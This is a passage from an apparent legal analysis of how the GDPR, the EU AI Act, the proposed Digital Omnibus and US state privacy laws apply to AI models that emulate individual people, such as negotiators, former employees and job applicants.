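A model may work out people's illnesses even though few people list them online. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases that shoppers wouldn't expect to reveal a pregnancy, such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls.

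The Court of Justice extended Article 9 to such deductions in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, including his partner's name, and an ethics commission would have published the declaration online. The Court held that Article 9 covered the name because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the controller was looking for it. A mistaken guess that the negotiator has cancer can therefore breach Article 9.

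If she has written publicly that she votes Green, the chain can rely on an exception in Article 9(2)(e) for information that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court read this exception narrowly in 2024. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his homosexuality in a public discussion, but the Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation gathered elsewhere to choose advertisements for him. Likewise, a post about voting Green would not allow the chain to deduce her religion from her holiday dates.

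The hardest question is whether Article 9 applies when nobody asks the emulation anything sensitive. Four thousand posts will almost certainly contain clues to someone's politics and health, and a capable model could find them on request. If that possibility is enough, Article 9 covers nearly every archive of personal writing, and hardly anyone could build an emulation without explicit consent. If it is not, the builder can hold a system that would reveal the person's health to whoever asks. The Court's broad wording favours the first reading, but the Court has not ruled on an emulation. A cautious builder would remove the obvious material and block questions about these subjects, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

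### What can she demand?

If the negotiator suspects that the model exists, she can ask the chain under Article 15 whether it holds data about her. The chain must normally reply within a month, give her a copy of the data, and tell her where it came from and why the chain uses it. She does not have to explain why she wants to know. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for a German patient who wanted his dental records because he was considering suing the dentist.

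The chain might reply that the emulation is a trade secret. Recital 63 lets a controller protect trade secrets but not refuse all information on that ground. The chain could probably withhold its software and the wording of its instructions to the model, while handing over the posts and what it had concluded about her. It could also rely on *YS* to withhold its own bargaining strategy. British law exempts records of the controller's intentions in negotiations with the person, if disclosure would be likely to harm the negotiations. This exemption does not obviously cover predictions of *her* intentions.

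Under Article 21 she can object, on grounds relating to her particular situation, to processing that relies on a legitimate interest. The chain must then stop unless it can show that it has compelling grounds that override her interests or that it needs the data for legal claims. Getting milk at a lower price is unlikely to be a compelling ground. If her objection succeeds, she can have the data erased under Article 17. She can also demand erasure if the chain never had a lawful basis, or once it no longer needs the data, which is presumably when the parties have signed.

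Many lawyers doubt that these rights work once data have gone into a model. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right to object as largely theoretical at that point, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution. Pistilli and Trevelin make the same point about withdrawing consent. They are right about a general model trained on millions of people, but an emulation of one person is much easier to delete. The chain can delete the prompt, the database and the adapter without retraining anything, and the general model underneath will keep working for everyone else. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that authorities can order the deletion of a whole model if someone developed it unlawfully. Such an order would be proportionate for a small file that imitates one person. A later section discusses whether anyone could verify the deletion.

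A successful objection binds only that chain. Her posts would remain public, and another buyer could build a new emulation from them the following week. She would have to discover it and object again.

### The former friend and the household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". The man who builds the *home-made chatbot* in his flat and shows it to nobody is almost certainly exempt, even if he uses ten years of intimate messages. His former friend cannot require him to explain himself, delete the chatbot or confirm that it exists. The exemption makes sense for address books and diaries, which the state should not inspect. But lawmakers wrote it when people could only read a private archive, and it now also covers a chatbot that answers in her place.

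The GDPR's household exemption ends when the person who built the model publishes it. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish had published web pages about her colleagues, including that one had injured her foot. The Court of Justice held that this was not a household activity, because an indefinite number of people could read the pages. The exemption would not cover a chatbot on a public website for the same reason. It is less certain whether it would cover a chatbot shared with five mutual friends.

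The Court also interprets "purely" strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man installed a camera to protect his family after attacks on their home. He could not use the exemption because the camera also filmed the street, a public space. The chatbot is easier to defend, since its builder already had the messages and isn't recording a public space.

The company that supplies the tool gets no such protection. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for household processing. If the company only stores the archive and runs the model on the man's instructions, its duties mainly concern security. If it also uses the conversations to improve its own products, it becomes a controller and needs a lawful basis for using the messages of a woman who has never been its customer. She might therefore do better to write to the company than to her former friend. The company may answer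 that it cannot tell which messages are hers, and Article 11 does not require it to collect extra information to find out. She would then have to give it enough detail to find them.

### The employee's messages, and everyone else's

The employer in the *workplace stand-in* case is a controller and can't use the household exemption. It holds the former employee's messages lawfully, but it collected them to run the business while she worked there. Training a system to replace her is a new purpose, so it has to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4).

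Consent is a weak basis because an employee may not feel free to refuse, and she can withdraw her consent later. The employment contract is not much help either, because it has ended. *Digital Omnibus* (beck-live, 2026) notes that a contract justifies processing only if the processing is genuinely necessary to perform it. The employer will probably have to rely on a legitimate interest in keeping her knowledge available.

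That interest is real, but the employer could often satisfy it with a searchable archive or a handover document, neither of which imitates her. A tool that answers "what did we promise this customer in 2023?" is easier to justify than one that replies in her manner and makes the decisions she would have made. Her expectations also matter. Employees know that a successor may read their work emails, but until recently few would have expected those emails to train an AI replacement. Private messages on a work account are a further problem. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had monitored his chat messages, and held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

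Article 88 allows each EU country to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, so the result may differ between, say, Germany and Ireland.

The archive also contains other people's personal data. Other people had sent most of the messages in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive, and customers will have written much of a sales or support archive. Under *Nowak*, the same information can relate to several people at once, as the examiner's comments in that case related to both the candidate and the examiner. If a customer writes that she missed a payment because of chemotherapy, her email is her personal data, and also health data, even though the employer wants it only for the former employee's reply.

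The employer cannot leave out the other side of each conversation, because the training examples need the messages she was replying to. It could replace names with codes, but under *EDPS v SRB* the messages would remain personal data for the employer if it can reconnect them with the customers. It must also notify all these people. With thousands of customers, it becomes more plausible to argue that notifying each one would take disproportionate effort, though the employer would then have to publish the information instead.

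These rights can conflict. If the former employee asks for a copy of everything the stand-in uses, Article 15(4) protects the customers whose messages are mixed with hers, and the employer will have to redact those messages. If a customer has her own messages erased, the stand-in loses part of the material about the employee. The GDPR has no special rule for an emulation that uses many people's data but imitates only one person.

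### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. These amendments are not law, but a separate part of the package, which delays some duties under the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

In April 2026, a draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected a new article allowing AI developers to rely on legitimate interests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the Council adopted on 21 October contains such an article, now numbered 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

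The European Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl reported that Parliament expected to do so in February 2027, but in December 2026 the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, wrote in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing GDPR therefore continues to apply, and the final text could still differ from the Council's.

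Article 88bis would state that developers and operators of AI systems may process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest. noyb, the privacy organisation Schrems founded, calls the article "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and reads it as making such processing automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f) and so keeps the balancing test. According to beck-live, the German lawyers Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers concluded that the Commission's version essentially confirmed existing law.

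The narrower reading seems better. Under it, the private forecast would face much the same test as today, because the chain's difficulties are with necessity and balancing, not with finding a legitimate interest. But noyb's concern has some basis. An article written specially for AI could encourage courts and authorities to give developers the benefit of the doubt, which would matter most in close cases like this one.

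The Council would also relax Article 9, but only for sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally. As Cornelißen explains, developers could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This exception suits a developer who trains a general model on a large part of the web, but it is a poor fit for someone emulating a particular woman, because they have usually collected her political and religious opinions on purpose to learn how she thinks.

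The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing wording but added Article 25a, a provision on coded data that resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Under that article, coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. They would become personal again once that party passed them to someone who can identify those people, and a contractor working on a controller's behalf would always remain covered, as Cornelißen notes. An employer therefore could not escape the GDPR by having a contractor train the stand-in on coded emails.

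Cornelißen says the Council's text would extend the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its lawful basis. Today the right mainly covers processing that relies on a legitimate interest or a public task, so the change could help someone whose employer claimed to need the emulation for her contract. But according to noyb, the article adds no real safeguard, because the existing duties would apply anyway.

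The Council would also make it easier for companies to refuse access requests they consider unfounded or excessive. This could do more practical harm than Article 88bis, because people cannot object to an emulation they are unable to find out about. Workers would be among those most affected. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A former employee who suspects that "Sales Assistant" is built on ten years of her emails would need to make the same kind of request.

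## When does European law restrict how an emulation is used?

Even if the supermarket chain in Rotterdam has a lawful basis for its model of the negotiator and she has not objected, two EU laws limit what the chain may do with the model's answers. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, bans a few uses, sets duties for others and requires labels on some systems.

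### What Article 22 prohibits

The leading ruling on Article 22, the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. The Court read the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Three conditions must all hold:

1. Someone or something makes a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.
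2. The decision rests "solely on automated processing, including profiling". A manager who approves whatever the system recommends does not change this. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human involved must have the authority and competence to reach a different result.
3. The decision has legal effects on the person, such as ending her contract, or affects her to a similar degree. Losing a job or a loan qualifies.

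A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) prohibits basing the decision on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction is awkward for emulations because the builder often can't tell whether clues to such matters in someone's posts affected a particular answer.

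### When a prediction counts as a decision

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

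The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain its method, and the lender could not have explained it, because it generally wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A claimant whose lender relies less on scores might lose.

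A recruitment agency might build an emulation of each job applicant from her posts and covering letter, put forty interview questions to it, and send the employer a mark out of 100. If the employer rejects everyone below 60, the agency's mark is probably a decision, even if the agency's contract calls it "advisory". The agency would then need an exception. It would struggle to show that using the emulation is necessary when the employer could interview the applicant by telephone. Her consent would be as doubtful as an employee's.

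The law is less certain if the employer builds the emulation itself. The Court's reasoning in *SCHUFA* concerned cases with three parties, where the company that makes the prediction and the company that acts on it can each blame the other. An employer that does both has all the relevant information. Any dispute would probably be about whether the manager who signed the rejection had really considered the application.

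A lender could use an emulation in a similar way. It might ask the model a hundred times whether the borrower would keep paying if she lost her job, get "no" 34 times and record a 34% risk. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers both this method, which works from the borrower's own words, and SCHUFA's, which compared people with groups who shared their characteristics.

But the lender's figure would be hard to defend, because it measures how much the model's answers vary, not how often borrowers like her default. Under Recital 71, controllers should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, and the German statute at issue in *SCHUFA* required a scientifically recognised method. Given the weak correlations Peng and colleagues found, a lender would need much better evidence for its own system.

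### Explaining an emulation's answer

If Article 22 applies, the person can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The main case on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

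The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and challenge the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A controller cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complicated. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

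The recruitment agency would learn more about why the emulation gave a poor answer by testing different inputs than by asking it. If asked, the model would generate a plausible reason in the applicant's manner, but that reason would not be a record of how the system worked. If the agency removed the posts about how she left her last job and the mark rose from 52 to 71, it could tell her that those posts had lowered her mark.

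If the system uses a prompt or a retrieval database, the agency only has to run it again without those posts. If it uses a fine-tuned adapter, the agency would have to train a second adapter without them. That takes little compute, but knowing which of several thousand posts to remove is harder.

### Uses that Article 22 doesn't restrict

Most uses a firm might have for the *private forecast* fall outside Article 22. If a buyer at the supermarket chain reads the forecast, considers it with last year's prices and chooses an opening offer, a human has made the decision. Even if software set the offer automatically, the price would mainly affect the dairy cooperative, and Article 22 protects only people. Article 22 could apply if the chain were hiring her and software used the model to automatically offer the lowest salary she would accept, because that offer could affect her significantly.

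The restriction usually doesn't cover simulating a customer's reaction either. A company that uses an emulation of her to decide whether to change a yoghurt pot isn't making a decision about her.

Persuasion is a more borderline case. A firm can test fifty versions of an email on an emulation of someone and automatically send that person the most effective one. According to the 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising often won't have a significant enough effect, but it can if it exploits a known vulnerability, for example by repeatedly offering expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty.

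A company can also avoid Article 22 by having an employee weigh the emulation's advice. This makes sense if the employee often disagrees with it. But a vivid answer that sounds like the applicant may influence her more than a number would, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she considered the advice or merely accepted it. In *SCHUFA*, lenders almost automatically refused applicants with low scores, which helped settle whether the score itself counted as a decision. No court has said how often an employee must disagree with an emulation for its output to be treated as only advice.

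The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would loosen Article 22 by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. This would remove the main objection to the recruitment agency's use of that exception. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the Council of the EU dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The present article still applies. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version with looser rules, which keep the strictest limits for decisions based on sensitive data.

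### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act applies mainly to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use, and deployers, who use them professionally. Someone who talks to their own home-made chatbot for purely personal reasons has no duties as a deployer. Businesses also have to comply with the GDPR, which the act leaves unaffected.

Article 5 of the act bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". An emulation could supply such predictions. The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A letting agency might break this rule if it built emulations of tenants from their old jokes and arguments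 online, used them to score each tenant's character, and refused flats to the lowest scorers. Scoring a borrower's finances to decide on a loan normally would not break it.

The act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Police therefore could not build an emulation of a man from his posts, ask it whether he would attack his neighbour and put him on a watch list because of the answer. They may use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to recital 42, people should be judged on their "actual behaviour". If that principle applied to all decisions, it would rule out many uses of emulations, but the act limits it to crime.

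A newer ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, videos, audio or "similar material" of an identifiable person without explicit consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added the ban to the act and explains that "realism" refers to the person's face, voice or body. A sexual chatbot that imitates a woman only in writing therefore seems to fall outside the ban.

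### High-risk uses

The act permits a longer list of "high-risk" uses subject to conditions. These include recruiting or assessing workers, judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and some police work. A provider can normally argue that a system on this list is not high-risk because it does only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people. The recruitment agency's emulations would therefore count as high-risk.

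These rules fill part of the gap in Article 22, because they also cover systems that only help a human decide. Providers must test their systems and design them so that humans can oversee them. Employers and lenders must tell people when they use such a system to make or assist a decision about them. Under Article 86 of the act, someone who is significantly harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played in it, even if a human made the final decision.

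Negotiating over milk is not on the list, so the *private forecast* is not high-risk unless the chain reuses it for something like recruitment. A *workplace stand-in* that answers colleagues' questions is not high-risk either, but it could become so if the employer used it to grade the remaining staff. AI systems meant to influence voters are on the list, except those whose output voters do not directly see. A party might rely on that exception if its staff tested slogans on an emulation of a voter and wrote the final leaflet themselves.

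Most of these protections are not yet available because the 2026 regulation postponed the main high-risk rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and credit assessment among the affected uses.

| Rule in the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and predicting crime solely from profiling | Since 2 February 2025 |
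| Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | From 2 December 2027 |

The postponement doesn't name Article 86, but the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so an applicant probably can't use it before December 2027. If the agency's tool is lawfully on the market before then, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Using the same tool to emulate a new applicant would probably not count as such a change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

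### Labels for chatbots and deepfakes

The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the disclosure duties were not part of this delay. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The seller of the *named chatbot* could comply by writing "You are chatting with an AI version of Jane Smith" above the conversation. The seller would not have to ask Smith for permission or disclose that she never agreed.

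The company behind the *talking avatar* must also disclose that its videos are artificial if they would otherwise seem authentic. This duty applies to deepfakes, which the act defines as image, audio or video content, so it does not cover the text chatbot. A separate disclosure duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, but users may not notice them.

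These rules protect the audience from deception more than they protect the person imitated. A company that sold the same labelled chatbot in the United Kingdom could even cite the label in its defence against a passing-off claim.

### Could the manipulation ban cover modelling itself?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act forbids modelling an individual as such. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation probably comes closest. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

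A company that sells worthless investment courses could build an emulation of a recently widowed pensioner and test ten thousand messages on it overnight. The emulation might reject most of them but agree when a message mentions her late husband's worries about money. The company would then send her that message, and she could lose her savings. A salesman who tried this in person would have one or two attempts, and she might notice him changing tactics. When the company tests its messages on an emulation, she sees only the one that worked. On this argument, an accurate emulation lets a company search for weaknesses in a person's judgement without giving them a chance to defend themselves, and regulators should treat that search as a manipulative technique even if every word of the final message is true.

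This argument is persuasive for the pensioner, whose age or circumstances might also bring her within the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. It is less persuasive as a general rule about emulations, because the same search might find the clearest explanation of a good pension, and people who write honest advice also choose words they expect to work. A slightly worse price for milk also does not look like significant harm. If a human salesman reads the emulation's suggestions and telephones the pensioner himself, the company could argue that he, not the AI system, used the technique. The courts have not yet settled this point.

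The ban also depends on how a system affects someone's behaviour. If the company builds the emulation and finds the message that would work but never contacts the pensioner, it has not manipulated her. She would have to rely on the GDPR's rules about her data to have the model deleted.

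## What do American privacy laws say about profiles and inferences?

As of 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records, bank records and data collected from young children. For most other data, protection depends on where a person lives. Twenty-two states had general privacy laws by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

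These state laws borrow much of the GDPR's vocabulary, but not its general requirement that a company have a lawful basis before it uses someone's data. A company can usually go ahead if it describes its purposes in a privacy notice, and the person then has to ask for a copy, ask for deletion or opt out of certain uses.

### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied since 2020. Its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn from other data "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects their preferences, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. Anyone building an emulation of a person wants to capture most of these traits.

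*Opinion No. 20-303*, by California's Attorney General and his deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), concludes that a company must show people the inferences it has itself made about them, unless it can show that an exception applies. Its examples of inferences include "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter", deduced from things like online purchases, social network posts or public records. Reed Smith's *CCPA's "right to know" includes inferences drawn from personal information* explains that the company must have derived the inference from personal information, whatever its source, and used the inference to create a profile. The company can withhold trade secrets. For example, a supermarket chain could probably withhold its software but would have to tell a negotiator that it had classified her as someone who concedes early.

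The opinion does not bind the courts, and it deals with conclusions that a company already holds. An emulation may contain none until someone asks it a question. Any of the model's answers that the chain has saved are clearly inferences about her, but the opinion is less helpful if the chain has only a fine-tuned adapter.

AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA, fills some of this gap. Since January 2025, personal information under the CCPA can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". An adapter trained on someone's emails should therefore be covered if it can produce facts about her, whereas European regulators still disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. The amendment does not explain how a company should respond if she requests a copy. The company could send her the adapter, but she couldn't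 read it and would need some technical help to query it.

The right to deletion is narrower than people might expect. The CCPA lets someone delete information that a business collected from her, which may not include posts it scraped from a website or conclusions it reached itself. Many other states, including Virginia, also cover data that a company obtained about her from elsewhere. Californians can use a single state website to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data, but a firm that builds a model and keeps it isn't a data broker, because data brokers are companies that sell personal information.

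### Public posts and small firms

If the Rotterdam supermarket chain and the head of sales it modelled had both been in Virginia, the state's privacy law would have given her almost no help with the *private forecast*. The law excludes publicly available information from personal data, including anything a business reasonably believes she made available to the general public. Posts she restricted to a specific audience would still count as personal data, but the chain used four thousand public ones. She could reasonably argue that the forecast isn't public, because the chain worked it out itself. However, the law also excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, and the chain modelled her because of her job selling milk.

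Many state privacy laws exempt public information, partly because legislators worried about the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treated the sale of data as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) (see the section on free speech). The exemption makes sense for a newspaper or a search engine, but it is harder to justify when a company combines thousands of harmless posts to predict something that none of them disclosed.

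The negotiator would do better in California, where the privacy law has covered business contacts since January 2023. The chain would not have to give her the posts, because California also exempts public information, but by Bonta and Lee's reasoning it would have to tell her what it had concluded from them. When they wrote, the exemption covered only government records. Since 2023 it has also covered what people publish about themselves. Bonta and Lee thought the amendments, which had not yet taken effect, would not change their conclusions. The chain could still argue that an inference drawn entirely from exempt posts is also exempt, and the question is unsettled.

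She would have to suspect that the model existed before she could make that argument. If she won, she could see the inferences and ask the chain to correct them, but she would not have the general right to object to the modelling that Article 21 of the GDPR would give her. California lets her stop a company from selling her information or sharing it for advertising, but the chain does neither.

Size matters as well. The CCPA applies to a company that meets any one of three tests:

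- Its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

A four-person consultancy that models thirty executives a year and charges its clients for advice meets none of these thresholds. Virginia's main test also uses a threshold of 100,000 people. Such thresholds suit the data industry, where a company typically holds a little information about a great many people, but they work poorly for emulation because a firm can build a detailed model of one person without holding data on anyone else. Texas exempts most small businesses instead of counting the people whose data they use.

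The exemption for public information also weakens any privacy claim by the writer in the *named chatbot* and *talking avatar* cases, since her columns and broadcasts are public. The man with the *home-made chatbot* isn't running a business, so these laws don't apply to him.

### Profiling that leads to a decision

Most state privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, but usually only when it contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, jobs or health care. Utah and Iowa offer no opt-out from profiling. None of the other states' opt-outs gives people a general right to refuse to be modelled.

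Minnesota adds a right to question the result of profiling. Suppose a letting agency there builds an emulation of an applicant from her emails, asks it how she would get on with the neighbours, and turns her down because of the answer. Since July 2025 she has been able to ask why the profiling led to that decision and, if feasible, what she could have done to get a different one. She can also review the data and, if the agency relied on something inaccurate, such as an email from another woman with the same name, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. Connecticut introduced a similar right in July 2026. But Minnesota exempts public information too, so the agency might avoid giving her these rights by using only her public posts.

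California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A company that uses automated technology to replace human judgement in a significant decision must tell people beforehand, explain the system if they ask and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules do not apply if a human understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of having their data used to train certain systems, including ones capable of generating deepfakes. This opt-out would have come much closer to regulating how emulations are built, but the regulator dropped it in 2025 after businesses objected.

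Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but it will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies even when a human makes the final decision, provided that the system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This matters for the recruitment agency that gave an emulated job applicant 52 out of 100. In California, an employer who properly considered the rest of her application could avoid the rules on automated decisions,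 but in Colorado the employer would still have to tell her that it was using the system. If it rejected her partly because of the mark, it would also have to explain within 30 days what role the mark had played.

She could then ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and for correction of inaccurate personal data. But the company does not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". It could keep its prediction that she would quarrel with her manager, even if she got it to remove a post that somebody else had written. An emulation produces little except opinions and predictions, so this exception greatly weakens the right to correction. The act also uses the definition of personal data in Colorado's existing privacy law, which excludes public information. The act might therefore not cover an emulation built only from public posts, though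 the agency's emulation also used her covering letter.

Selling milk to a supermarket is not on Colorado's list, so the act wouldn't help with the private forecast. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, adds that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt. For example, insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules count as complying with the act in their insurance business.

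### The former employee

The difference between California and the rest of the country is unusually clear for the *workplace stand-in*. Many state privacy laws exclude data about employees, as the law firm Hunton notes. Virginia's privacy law wouldn't apply to a former saleswoman whose employer trained a model on ten years of her emails. Colorado's new act does count employees as consumers, but only when a system influences one of the decisions it covers, and a stand-in that answers colleagues' questions makes no such decisions.

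The exemption for employees in California's privacy law expired at the end of 2022. A former employee in California can now ask her employer, if it is large enough, what it holds about her and request a copy. She can also ask it to delete the messages she wrote, since it presumably collected them from her. Under AB 1008, she can argue that the adapter trained on those messages is personal information too.

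The employer could plausibly refuse a deletion request, because the CCPA allows it to keep information for internal uses that are reasonably aligned with the employee's expectations, given her relationship with the business. As under the GDPR, a searchable archive should pass this test more easily than an AI replacement. An employer could try to change those expectations by describing the practice in its staff privacy notice, which would weaken future employees' case for deletion.

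California also requires companies to write risk assessments for certain activities, including using software to infer a worker's performance, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation of her at work. An employer that recorded everything a worker typed in order to build an AI stand-in for her would probably need to write one, but an employer that reused her old mailbox might not.

### The bill in Congress

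House Republicans introduced a national privacy bill in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, would give people nationwide rights to see, correct and delete their data. It would also bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions. At a subcommittee hearing in June, Democrats objected that the bill would weaken protection in states with stronger laws, as Roll Call reported. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to committee in April. Like the NO FAKES Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

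The bill would do very little about emulations. It excludes public information and people acting in a commercial or employment context, so it would not help the negotiator or the former employee. Its profiling opt-out applies only if a company makes a decision with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention" that denies someone health care, rented housing or a job. A lender could refuse a mortgage because of an emulation's answer without triggering the opt-out. It is also unclear how the opt-out would work for job applicants, since a company could argue that they are acting in an employment context and so are not consumers.

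Californians would lose the most under the bill, because it would probably override their right to see inferences about them and their protection as employees. A separate House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). That proposal could threaten Colorado's act as well.

### Who can sue?

Almost nobody can sue under the state privacy laws themselves. Californians can sue over certain data breaches but not over other violations of the CCPA, as Bonta and Lee explain. If the supermarket chain ignored the negotiator's request, she could only complain to the Attorney General or the state's privacy regulator, either of which might have more urgent cases. In Virginia, Minnesota and Colorado, she would depend on the state's attorney general. Colorado's new act normally gives companies 60 days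 to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but not if they broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The SECURE Data Act would also leave enforcement to regulators. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices and has ordered companies to delete models. The section on removing emulations covers that remedy.

People sometimes succeed under other laws. Thomson Reuters, for example, agreed to pay $27.5 million to settle the surviving claims in *Brooks*, the case over its dossiers. Some biometric laws, covered in the next section, also let individuals sue.

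The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may be the most useful law for people who are emulated in hiring or lending decisions. It covers companies that supply others with reports on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. It has no general exemption for public information, and individuals can sue under it. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that it had marketed profiles, based partly on social networks, to recruiters without following the act. A recruitment agency that emulates applicants and sells their scores to employers could face a similar claim. The act doesn't cover a firm that models someone for its own use, because the firm isn't supplying a report to anyone.

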